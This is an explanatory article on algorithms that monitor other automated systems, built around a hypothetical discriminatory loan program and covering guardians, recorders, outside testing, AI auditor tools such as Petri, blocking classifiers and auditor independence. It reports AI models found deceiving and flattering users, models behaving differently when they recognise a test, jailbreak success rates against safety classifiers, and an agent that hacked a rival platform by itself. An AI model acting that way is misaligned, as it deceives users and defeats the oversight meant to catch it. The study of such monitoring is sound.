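# Third-party algorithms that monitor other algorithms, and who remains responsible

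## The proposal that algorithms should watch algorithms

A monitoring algorithm, or monitor, is a program or device that records, tests or blocks what another automated system does. The system it watches, called the operational system, does the actual work, such as granting or refusing loans, steering a car or ranking search results. Automatic safeguards are old (the circuit breaker in a house is one), but the proposal that learning systems need other software to keep them within the law took shape around 2016. Some who adopted the proposal added that the monitor should belong to an outsider rather than to the business that uses the system. It is then less clear who is responsible if the monitor lets a wrongful decision through. The business may feel that the fault now lies elsewhere, and the person who suffered the decision may well disagree.

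### The parties

When a bank uses a program it bought to decide on loans, the company that built the program is the developer. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the program on other people. The loan applicant is the affected person, who had no part in choosing the program and usually cannot inspect it. If an outside company runs a monitor on the program, that company is the monitor provider.

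Names for these parties vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and European regulation, calls the bank the "user" and the affected person the "recipient", and reserves "deployer" for intermediary firms that adapt a general model to a particular trade. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the bank the "deployer". The labels matter less than what each party knows. In Reed and colleagues' account, the developer knows its product's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the bank knows its own use but may not know the weaknesses. A monitor provider is another party with partial knowledge. It may see in great detail what the program does to applicants, but it did not build the program and does not set the bank's lending policy.

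Writers on auditing also sort checks by who carries them out. They all agree that a company examining its own product makes a first-party check, but they define other checks differently, so the label for a monitor that the bank pays for depends on the definition used. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party check as one that a party to a contract, or someone that party hires, makes on the other side, and a third-party check as one made by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit. Under these definitions, the bank's monitor is a second party when it tests the developer's product for the bank, and a third party when it vouches for the bank's own lending. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies auditors only by whether they have a contract with the developer. The bank's monitor has none, so it counts as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability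 and Back* (2024) classifies auditors by whether the audited organisation hired them. It would call the bank's monitor "external" and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others whom the bank did not hire.

A broad definition works best for the bank case. A third-party monitor is one that neither the deployer nor the developer provides or controls. Payment alone does not disqualify a provider, though how easily payment leads to control is a separate question.

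### The bank that forbade the use of race

The best-known early version of the proposal came from Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They are father and son, according to UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016), which announced their essay *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that August. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), a law article published that autumn, builds the argument around an imaginary lawsuit.

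Plaintiffs sue a bank for rejecting a disproportionate number of loan applications from African Americans. The bank's officials reply that a program has made these decisions for three years, and that when they chose it they stipulated that it must not use race or any stand-in for race, such as zip code. The plaintiffs then show that the bank refused African American applicants whose credit scores were as good as or better than those of Caucasian applicants it accepted. The court finds that the program discriminated.

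This could happen even if the bank kept its word. A learning program of this kind searches past cases for facts that go with repayment. Removing race and zip code leaves other facts that tend to go with race, and a program that weighs many of them together can sort applicants much as it would have if race and zip code had been included. The Etzionis suggest that the program may have "learned" from the data to treat race as an efficient substitute for class, education and geography. This could happen without anyone at the bank or the developer intending it.

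A finding of discrimination leaves open whether somebody deliberately programmed the algorithm to discriminate, and included the stipulation without meaning it, or whether the program came to discriminate on its own. The court has to decide which happened, because the law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly than unintended ones. According to the Etzionis, an expert witness could not help, since no human being can read such a program and distinguish what the programmers did from what the program did itself.

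The Etzionis' bank had no outside monitor. Suppose an independent company had used its own program from the first day to compare the bank program's decisions across groups of applicants, had reported to the bank, and had raised no alarm in three years. The refused applicants would have lost just as much, but the bank could also point to the monitoring program and the company that ran it when asked who was responsible.

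### Why unaided people could not do the checking

The Etzionis argue that operational systems change after launch, are opaque, and act on their own. They conclude that auditors, inspectors and police cannot keep such systems within the law without the help of other AI programs, which they call AI Guardians.

The claim about change concerns systems that keep collecting data in use and revise their internal rules accordingly. The Etzionis' example is a self-driving car whose software learns to speed from the cars around it. A test before the car goes on the road would show little about how it would drive a year later, so they reject advance certification. But learning in use is a design choice. A developer can freeze a program at launch and release every change as a new version that can be tested again, and a bank can require this in its contract. Legislators have not given up on certification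 either. Reed and colleagues point to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which in effect provides for a driving test for the vehicle itself.

The claim is stronger for AI agents, programs that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves, because an agent's behaviour can drift as its interactions accumulate. Even a loan program that is never updated can start to make mistakes if the bank's mix of applicants changes. These are reasons to check a system repeatedly, but they do not settle whether a person or a program should do the checking.

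The Etzionis borrow a distinction between three kinds of opacity from Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley. A program may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the public lacks the training to follow it, or because its scale makes it too hard for even the people who wrote it to understand. A court order can lift secrecy and an expert can make up for lack of training, so the argument for guardians depends on the opacity that comes from scale.

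People can find out what a program does without reading its code. In the Etzionis' own lawsuit, the plaintiffs prove discrimination by comparing credit scores with decisions, without examining the program itself. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, a paper on how societies might govern algorithms, argues that source code reveals little about a learning program because discrimination often emerges only when the program processes data. He adds that societies also judge people by their behaviour rather than their brain circuitry. Oren Etzioni and Li later recommended much the same method in *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*. They propose putting hypothetical cases to a system from outside, for instance by asking what happens if loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood. A neutral third party can do this without the developer having to expose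 its trade secrets.

Such tests can show that the program treated equally creditworthy people differently, but not why, or whether anyone at the bank wanted that. The Etzionis hope that a second program could examine the first and tell deliberate bias from learned bias. But they also complain that the loan program keeps no record of the steps behind its decisions, and a second program could no more examine a missing record than an expert witness could. The second program could still test the loan program in its present state, but if the loan program has kept learning, that is not the state that produced the refusal. Besides, intent is a fact about people, and courts have ordinary evidence for it, such as the bank's specification, its correspondence with the developer and the testimony of its staff.

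The remaining claim is that these systems are autonomous, in that they make many choices without asking anyone and may even act against their programmers' guidelines. The Etzionis' everyday example is automatic emergency braking, which sometimes stops a car for no good reason. That looks more like a failure to carry out the design than an autonomous choice to depart from it. Oren Etzioni had played down autonomy a few months earlier. MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) reported that Etzioni told a White House workshop in May 2016 that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, was "still 99 percent human work", adding that "'My robot did it' is not an excuse." The legal scholar Jack Balkin told the same workshop that the problem was humans using technological tools to oppress other humans, in finance among other fields.

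This objection is outdated as a description of the technology. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which an agent has when it picks its own means, and they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about a rogue OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. The objection still holds as a point about responsibility, because the bank in the lawsuit chose the goal, chose to let a program find the means, and chose to act on the results.

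Even if all three claims hold, they support AI Guardians less directly than the Etzionis suggest. They show at most that *unaided* people cannot do the checking, and the aid can be quite modest. A table of past decisions and a competent statistician would probably have exposed the bank's program within months. The argument is strongest on volume and speed. A program can look at every decision as it happens, using a tiny fraction of the time and resources that people would need, and the Etzionis count this among the advantages of guardians. The program need not be very clever. They compare it to a circuit breaker, which is quite reliable and far simpler than the electrical system it protects. They also say that a guardian has no motives or interests of its own, and is therefore less likely than a human inspector to violate the privacy or intellectual property of those it reviews. This may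 be true of the program, but the company that runs it has its own interests.

### Five kinds of guardian

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* lists five kinds of guardian, and the law article supplies some of the better examples.

- An interrogator investigates after the event. If a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan, the interrogator would establish whether the program used medical records that someone had obtained illegally, or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements.
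- An auditor looks for a particular fault in what a system produces, for instance whether financial planning software steers customers towards investments in which its developers have a stake.
- A monitor, in the Etzionis' narrower sense of the word, runs alongside the system all the time, as in a self-driving car that might otherwise learn to speed.
- An enforcer acts on what it finds. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, it warns the contractor, and if the contractor ignores the warnings, it alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance.
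- An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and guides that person's other programs accordingly, for example by having a financial program invest only in socially responsible companies.

The ethics bot does not fit well with the others, because it serves the values of whoever uses the system. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018), an early discussion of the proposal, describes it as a special type that could guide another operational system. In the lending case the user is the bank, so an ethics bot would help a refused applicant only to the extent that the bank's values already favored the applicant.

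In the lawsuit, the court needs an interrogator, which Etzioni and Etzioni introduce as a way to help courts determine intent, responsibility and liability. Courts use it after the harm, and it has no part in the decision that caused it. The outside monitor in the extended bank case, by contrast, was running while the program refused the applicants. Its provider had three years to notice a pattern, and the bank can now cite the absence of alerts in its own defence.

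The Etzionis allowed for guardians that belong to insiders as well as outsiders. They expected programmers to build some at the request of a system's owners and users, and courts and law enforcement authorities to use others. A carmaker that fits its own cars with a guardian against speeding, for example, is making a first-party check.

### Rahwan and Shneiderman

Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, discussed the proposal as a way to secure compliance, under the heading "Algorithms Watching Algorithms". Rahwan begins with human auditors, who might send sample job applications through a matching program to see whether it discriminates on irrelevant grounds. But a system may behave well only while someone is testing it. Rahwan cites the "defeat device", a feature that disables a car's emissions controls on the road even though the car passes the official test. The remedy is to keep monitoring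 the system under real conditions, and automation helps with this.

This seems a stronger reason for monitors than opacity, because it applies even to a system whose outputs anyone can test. It also requires only fairly simple technology. Rahwan compares oversight programs to spam filters, and imagines one that measures the bias of a news-filtering algorithm in real time and raises an alarm when the bias passes a set threshold. The monitor in the bank case does roughly the same for loan refusals.

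Rahwan also gives two reasons for keeping a human in charge of an automated system. The human can spot and correct misbehaviour, and can be an "accountable entity", someone who bears the consequences of mistakes and so has a reason to prevent them. A monitor could plausibly do much of the spotting. Rahwan does not suggest that it could also be the accountable entity, and finds it hard to think of an alternative to a human in that role until someone discovers how to punish an algorithm.

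Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was more concerned with who oversees algorithms than with whether the oversight is automatic. Shneiderman's November 2016 opinion article in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, called for independent oversight of "faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms". The lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017) divide oversight into three stages. Planning oversight comes before a system goes into use. Continuous monitoring takes place while the system is running, on the model of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Retrospective analysis follows a failure, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

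The institution proposed alongside this was a National Algorithm Safety Board. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* described it as an independent third party that would review how programs work, investigate their failures and inform the public. The slides also cover how independent an overseer is and whether it has the power to demand evidence and enforce its recommendations, which the Etzionis did not address.

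Shneiderman's overseers are people in public bodies, and they need evidence to work from. GeekWire reported that in 2019 Shneiderman asked for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm". Such a recorder would log what the loan program did at the time, a record the Etzionis' interrogator lacked. None of the Etzionis' five guardians has the specific job of keeping this record.

Shneiderman did not offer oversight as a substitute for liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. In the same slides, Shneiderman rules out "hold harmless" contracts, in which one party agrees in advance not to hold the other responsible for certain losses. In an interview for Science Friday's *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable*, Shneiderman said, citing lawyer friends, that existing liability law was probably good enough but that somebody had to use it.

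Ten years on, independent checking is still proposed more often than it is done. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI systems as a whole, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals. Meanwhile, in July 2026, the Mills Review recommended that the FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, build and adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". If it does, the FCA's program and a hired third party's may eventually both monitor a bank's loan program.

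### Who stays responsible

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis briefly say who should be responsible for an operational system. They admit they have no new solution to the old problem of who guards the guardians, and ask for an off-switch on both operational and oversight programs so that people keep ultimate control. Their reason is that "those who build and employ these technologies are to be held responsible" for programming and using them. They introduce this with "given that", treating responsibility as a premise for human authority over the machines, and don't defend it separately. Oren Etzioni returned to the point in an essay reprinted by The Community Voice as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which proposed amending the common law so that nobody could plead that an AI system did something they "couldn't understand or anticipate".

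It is unclear how this applies when there is an outside monitor. "Those who build and employ" covers both the developer and the bank without dividing responsibility between them. It arguably covers the monitor provider too, since a monitor is also a technology that somebody builds. The bank also has a better excuse than before. Instead of blaming its program, it can say that it bought the program on strict conditions, hired an independent company to monitor it, and heard of no problem in three years. The bank would be claiming that it took care, which people often accept as an excuse.

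*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a close human parallel, a person who reviews three hundred of a loan-servicing agent's proposals a day and approves its freezing of customers' accounts. The book argues that the business is still responsible for the frozen accounts and that the reviewer's approval transfers none of that responsibility, although it notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer. Unlike this reviewer, a third-party monitor does not tire, and it belongs to a separate company that has agreed to do the monitoring. These differences might affect whether adding a monitor reduces the bank's responsibility.

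## How a monitoring algorithm does its work

Before the outside company can switch on its monitor at the bank, somebody has to decide what data the monitor will receive, what rule it will check the data against, how large a departure from the rule will set off an alarm, who will receive the alarm, and what the monitor can do in response. Every monitor requires these decisions, from a flight recorder to an AI model that vets another model's actions. At the bank, a poor choice on any of them can let a wrongful refusal through.

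What the monitor can detect depends mostly on the data the bank and the developer agree to share. A list of approvals and refusals is enough for counting. To compare similar applicants, the monitor also needs their applications, and to measure how close a refusal was, it needs the program's internal score. It also needs each applicant's group, but a bank that has forbidden the use of race may never have recorded it. The provider may then have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds errors. Some of the evidence is outside the bank. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers may each hold some of the signs of a failure, so none of them sees the whole. Other banks that use the same loan program, for instance, may already have had complaints about it.

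A program cannot calculate "do not discriminate", so the rule has to be stated in a form that it can calculate. Rahwan describes a cultural divide between the people involved. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting violations of principle but cannot always state what they expect in a form that engineers can use, while engineers cannot always describe a system's behaviour in terms that lawyers and ethicists can easily understand. He notes that even fairness has many mathematical definitions. Somebody has to pick one for the bank, and that is a policy decision even if it looks like a technical setting.

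The monitor raises an alarm when the departure it measures exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, which are alarms about proper decisions, while a higher one produces more missed violations, which are wrongful decisions that raise no alarm.

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), separates monitoring from intervening, and argues that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the control to change it. Of the framework's three layers of oversight, a loan officer at the bank who can overturn a single decision would belong to the real-time layer, staff who can retrain or replace the program to the systemic layer, and a compliance officer who can enforce the law or the contract to the compliance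 layer. An alarm about one odd refusal is of little use to the staff who retrain the program, just as a loan officer can do little about a quarterly statistic. Sidhu and colleagues note that when alarms are frequent, staff spend a good deal of time sorting genuine incidents from false alarms and judging how serious each one is.

Monitors differ most in their power to act. A recorder keeps evidence for later. An auditing program tests how the operational system behaves and reports what it finds. A blocking monitor can stop an action before it takes effect. A single product may do more than one of these jobs. The Etzionis' five guardians mostly fit this scheme. Their auditor is an auditing program, and an enforcer that suspends a clearance is close to a blocking monitor.

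### A fairness test on the bank's loans

Suppose that in one quarter 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the bank. The program approves 600 applicants from group A and 450 from group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 45%. The monitor divides the lower rate by the higher:

0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

It then compares the result with a threshold of 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The provider uses the rule because it is simple and familiar, although it was not written for lending. Since 0.75 is below 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm. Thirty more approvals in group B would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8, and the monitor would not have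 raised an alarm.

The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. With 20 applicants in each group, 12 approvals against 9 also gives 0.75, but one more approval in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. Even if the program approved both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap of three or more approvals would occur by chance about four times in ten. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce the gap in the example. A monitor should therefore check the sample size as well as the ratio.

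The result also depends on whether the monitor counts approvals or refusals. If the bank approved 96% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio of approvals would be 0.83 and the test would raise no alarm. But the refusal rates would be 4% and 20%, so people in the second group would be five times as likely to be refused.

The test cannot show what caused the gap. In the following breakdown of the original figures, the program treats applicants with similar credit scores exactly alike:

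| Credit score | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 | 480 (80%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Lower | 400 | 120 (30%) | 700 | 210 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

The whole gap here comes from the different mix of scores in the two groups. But the same totals, and so the same ratio of 0.75, could arise if both groups had the same mix and the program approved fewer people from group B at every score level. This is why the plaintiffs in the Etzionis' lawsuit compared applicants with similar credit scores.

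Equal treatment within each band would not rule out discrimination by the bank if the credit scores understated how reliably people in group B repay. To check the scores, the monitor would need to know who repays, but the bank finds that out only for the people it lends to.

The ratio also does not show whether anyone intended the gap. An alarm at 0.75 is a reason to investigate further, and the investigator will need records.

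### Recorders

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Lab, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. Their project has since built and tested several versions of the recorder, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

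*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard that specifies what a robot's data recorder should log. Every entry carries a date and time. An entry can hold what the robot's sensors detected, what its controller told each motor to do, and what the motor actually did. Recording the last two separately helps an investigator tell a bad decision from a mechanical fault. By default, the recorder might log motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten, and the user's commands as they arrive. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest entries.

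The standard requires a log to include the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. It also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, such as turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right, but this field is optional. A compliant log may therefore give an investigator somebody to question but no explanation of what the robot did.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's work. Winfield and colleagues point out an exception in their own plans, because a robot that consulted its log to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule. Such a recorder can help people understand a harm afterwards and perhaps prevent the next one, but it cannot prevent a harm while it is happening.

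The device is modelled on recorders in aircraft and cars. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 quantities. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives their typical memory as 17 to 25 hours. A car's event data recorder keeps data only from the moments before a crash. A 2006 US rule required it to store five seconds of data, with each quantity recorded twice a second.

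The five-second recording window turned out to be too short. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety regulator, cites research in which it captured less than 1% of the total time of events at intersections. The newer requirement is 20 seconds at ten readings per second, which covers up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including a rolling stop or a run red light. Most manufacturers will phase it in between September 2028 and September 2031. It applies only to cars that have a recorder, and NHTSA gave manufacturers extra time partly because some might otherwise have disabled their recorders. NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder.

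An engineering body had also asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for a different device, which records whether a human or the automated system was driving. NHTSA declined, saying this was outside the scope of the proposal. The rule therefore requires evidence of how a car moved before a crash but not of who or what was driving it, which is often the first thing people want to know when they argue over responsibility.

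A recorder for the bank's loan program would face the same problem, because someone must decide in advance what it records. To reconstruct a refusal three years later, an investigator would need the application exactly as the program received it, the version of the program then in use, the score it produced, the cut-off for approval and the final decision. If the log lacks the version number and the developer has since updated the program, rerunning the application may give a different answer and prove nothing. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change to the system and what safeguards existed at the time. Those records could show whether the bank had lowered its standards for the program, which a log of scores would not.

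The bank would also have to settle who may read the log, and neither the rule for cars nor the rule for aircraft would help a refused applicant much. In the US, a car recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others may read them only under listed exceptions, such as safety research that does not disclose the person's identity. Under that rule, the bank would own its log. Winfield and colleagues explain that information gathered in major aviation accident investigations may serve only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This restriction encourages people to speak openly, but in lending it would keep the log out of the applicants' lawsuit.

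For robot accidents, the same researchers propose a team with an independent leader, independent experts on human-robot interaction and on the robot's hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The equivalent for a loan program would include people from the bank and the developer, and the applicant would be a witness.

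*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), describes an accident they staged in February 2024 to test how well a recorder works in practice. Volunteers acted out a scene in a warehouse. A worker, "Paul", wears a powered frame that helps his arms to lift. He scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against advice, and a box falls on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone involved and examined the recorder's log, which stored 12 readings every second.

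The log showed that a loss of power caused the second accident. Every reading dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the investigators correctly concluded that the frame had lost all power. The organisers had planned the power cut. The character of the senior manager had suspected that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement, and without the log the injured man might well have been blamed for a fault in the machine.

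The scuffle was harder to investigate. Paul denied pushing his colleague, and the log showed no movement of the frame's arms at the time. But the sensors that read the wearer's muscle signals had accidentally failed to record that day, which was not in the script, so the investigators could not be confident that he was telling the truth. Their recommendations included an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail. A single staged event with two investigators cannot show how often such logs settle a dispute, but it does show that a recorder can fail without anyone noticing until they need it.

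*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the black box should also record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that checks planned actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This is plausible if the robot reasons through explicit rules that a person can read. But if a program has learned from data how to weigh hundreds of facts together, a complete log of its internal states may be little more than a very long list of numbers. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, are more cautious. They want a robot to give an account of its own actions, but they would not accept that account at face value. They see the safety mechanism as the whole investigation, in which people compare the log with what witnesses and experts tell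 them.

### Testing a system from outside

An auditing program can test an algorithm without waiting for something to go wrong. The oldest method is the paired test, in which the tester submits two applications that differ in one detail and compares the answers. Researchers tested employers this way long before AI, by sending out pairs of fictitious CVs under different names. An auditing program can repeat the test thousands of times. It might take 5,000 past applications to the bank, change the neighbourhood in each, as Etzioni and Li suggest, resubmit them, and count how many decisions change.

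A paired test can show whether a particular detail affected a decision, which the approval ratio cannot, because the tester controls what changes. If two applications differ only in neighbourhood and get different answers, the neighbourhood caused the difference, provided the program gives consistent answers to identical applications. But the test covers only the details that somebody thought to vary. A program that infers race from 40 facts at once may not change its answer when one of them changes, and changing all 40 creates a different applicant, whom the bank might have good reason to treat differently.

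Many systems, such as news feeds and advertising systems, respond to a person's history rather than to an application. To test one, the tester can invent users, give each an account and a browsing pattern, and record what the system shows them. The tester knows exactly how the invented users differ, but they may not behave much like real people, so the results may not hold for real users.

Researchers can also collect data through browser plug-ins, small programs that volunteers add to their web browsers. With a volunteer's consent, a plug-in can copy what a website shows and send it to researchers, who compare what different people saw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a plug-in to let volunteers report recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching. The data come from real people with real histories, and researchers do not depend on the company to choose what the researchers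 see. However, volunteers are rarely typical, and they may differ from one another in many ways besides the one being studied. The data may also include private details about volunteers.

A plug-in would probably give the bank's monitor provider little information about refusals, since each applicant sees only one decision. It could be useful before people apply, by showing whether the bank's website offers different visitors different loans or interest rates. An approval ratio would not show this, because people who don't see an offer don't apply for it and so are not counted.

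### AI models that question other models

None of these tests works very well on a chatbot or an AI agent, which can respond to an unlimited range of requests over a long conversation. People can write only a limited number of test conversations by hand, so several organisations use one AI model to generate questions for another.

The best documented of these tools is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025 as open-source software that anyone may use or alter. An auditor model sets up a situation and plays the people in it, such as a user with a request. The model under test responds, often over many turns. A judge model then reads the transcripts and scores them for signs of misconduct. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) lists these as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests.

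In its first tests, on 14 leading models, Petri found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Whistleblowing here means that a model reports apparent wrongdoing to others on its own initiative. Whether that is misconduct depends on the situation, and a judge model can apply only the standard that somebody gives it.

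Later versions have tried to make the tests more realistic. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, much like the car in Rahwan's example that passes its emissions test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios, and mentioned recent work with the tool at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. According to Anthropic, an add-on named Dish can run the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in actual use. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri covers many.

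Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these were first-party checks. At the release of version 3.0, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Even with an outside developer, an audit's independence still depends on who runs it and on which model.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes a related tool called Docent, which uses language models to search and summarise large collections of agents' transcripts from both tests and real work. This helps a reviewer who has 10,000 transcripts and time to read 50.

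Petri would suit an assistant that talks to borrowers, but not the bank's loan program, which is not a chatbot. An auditor model could play a customer who has lost a job and test whether the assistant hides a cheaper repayment plan. Petri would produce graded transcripts, and a person at the bank or the monitor provider should read at least the worst of them, because the judge can be wrong. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, a commentary by the public administration scholar Alan Shark, also raises the concern that two models trained on similar data may share blind spots. It says some financial firms already use AI to double-check their fraud-detection models, but it names none of them and gives no results.

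### Blocking monitors

A blocking monitor checks a decision before it takes effect. The simplest kind is a classifier, a program that sorts text or a proposed action into categories such as allowed and forbidden, usually by giving it a score and comparing the score with a threshold. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers use several monitors in sequence. Fast classifiers screen what users send to a model and what it sends back, and slower, more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast classifiers cannot detect. The later checks can find more but generally come too late to stop the original answer.

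When the monitored system is an AI agent, the monitor has to stop actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file. Some software companies use the term "guardian agent" for an AI program that reviews another agent's actions. In the blocking version, the working agent proposes a step and waits. The guardian compares the proposal with the agent's task, its permissions and the deployer's rules, then approves it, refuses it or passes it to a person. For example, if the bank's loan-servicing agent proposed freezing a customer's account, a guardian could check that the file contains a missed payment and that the agent has authority to freeze accounts of that kind.

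The deployer also has to decide whether actions should go ahead unchecked or stop when the guardian itself breaks down. Letting them go ahead removes the protection, while stopping them all halts the bank's service. Stopping can also be unsafe. In the staged warehouse accident, the frame went rigid when it lost power, and Paul could not raise his hands to protect his face. The investigators recommended a fail-safe so that a power failure could not freeze the frame under load.

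Loan refusals are awkward to block because doing so only delays the decision until somebody at the bank makes it again, whereas blocking a payment leaves the money where it was. The monitor also cannot apply the four-fifths rule to one refusal, since the ratio can only be calculated for groups. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of oversight that works on data from days or weeks of decisions. A blocking monitor could instead run a paired test on a single refusal by immediately resubmitting the application with a different neighbourhood and holding the refusal if the answer changes, though this would have the same weakness as any paired test.

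Published error rates for blocking monitors are fairly rare. In early 2025, Anthropic published some for classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for help with weapons of mass destruction. In a test with 10,000 artificial prompts written to get past the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 4.4% is roughly the whole system's missed-violation rate. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, which is roughly their false-alarm rate. Anthropic began using classifiers of this type regularly with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The percentages come from the earlier test, so they are only a guide to the deployed version's performance, and real attackers may do better or worse than artificial prompts.

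This monitor belongs to the developer. A bank that builds a customer assistant on Claude gets the classifiers with the model but does not run them, and they screen for content about weapons, not for unfair lending. For the bank, they are neither an in-house monitor nor a third-party one.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This is broader evidence of what automated monitors miss, but it is not strictly a missed-violation rate, because incidents include technical failures that harm nobody's rights, and a person may sometimes have been quicker than the monitor. The figure also covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Customers notice when a cloud service stops working, but a refused applicant sees one refusal and cannot easily tell whether it is part of a pattern.

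## What makes a monitor independent

Unlike a refused applicant, the company that runs the bank's monitor can see a pattern in the refusals. Whether anyone else hears of the pattern depends partly on how well the monitor works and partly on the company's relationship with the bank. Even a separate business with its own staff and program may have good reasons not to upset the bank.

The provider's freedom to report what it finds depends on who appoints and pays it, who controls its access to data, who may publish its findings, and whether the bank can dismiss it for reporting bad news.

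### The bank's contract

Suppose the bank and the provider sign an ordinary commercial contract. The bank chooses the provider from several bidders and pays a fixed annual fee. Every night it sends the provider a file of the day's decisions. The findings are confidential, and either side can end the contract with three months' notice. None of this is improper, and the provider is still a separate company that takes no orders from the bank.

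An independent monitor's provider is paid the same fee whether or not the monitor raises alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI, treats this as necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. A provider in that position can avoid alarms without falsifying anything. It can compare approval rates where refusal rates would have raised an alarm, or set the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.8, and defend either choice as a technical judgement.

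The pressure on the provider grows with the bank's share of its income. Rules for other kinds of auditor often treat a client as a threat to independence once it accounts for 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. The pressure also grows if the provider hopes to sell the bank something else. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which private car emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits.

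Under this contract the bank also controls access, since it decides what goes into the nightly file. It could leave out one type of loan or the program's internal scores. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit the company, the audit reviewed the documentation of just one assessment and included no independent evaluation of HireVue's data or models. A stronger contract would let the bank's monitor provider collect records directly from the loan program. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

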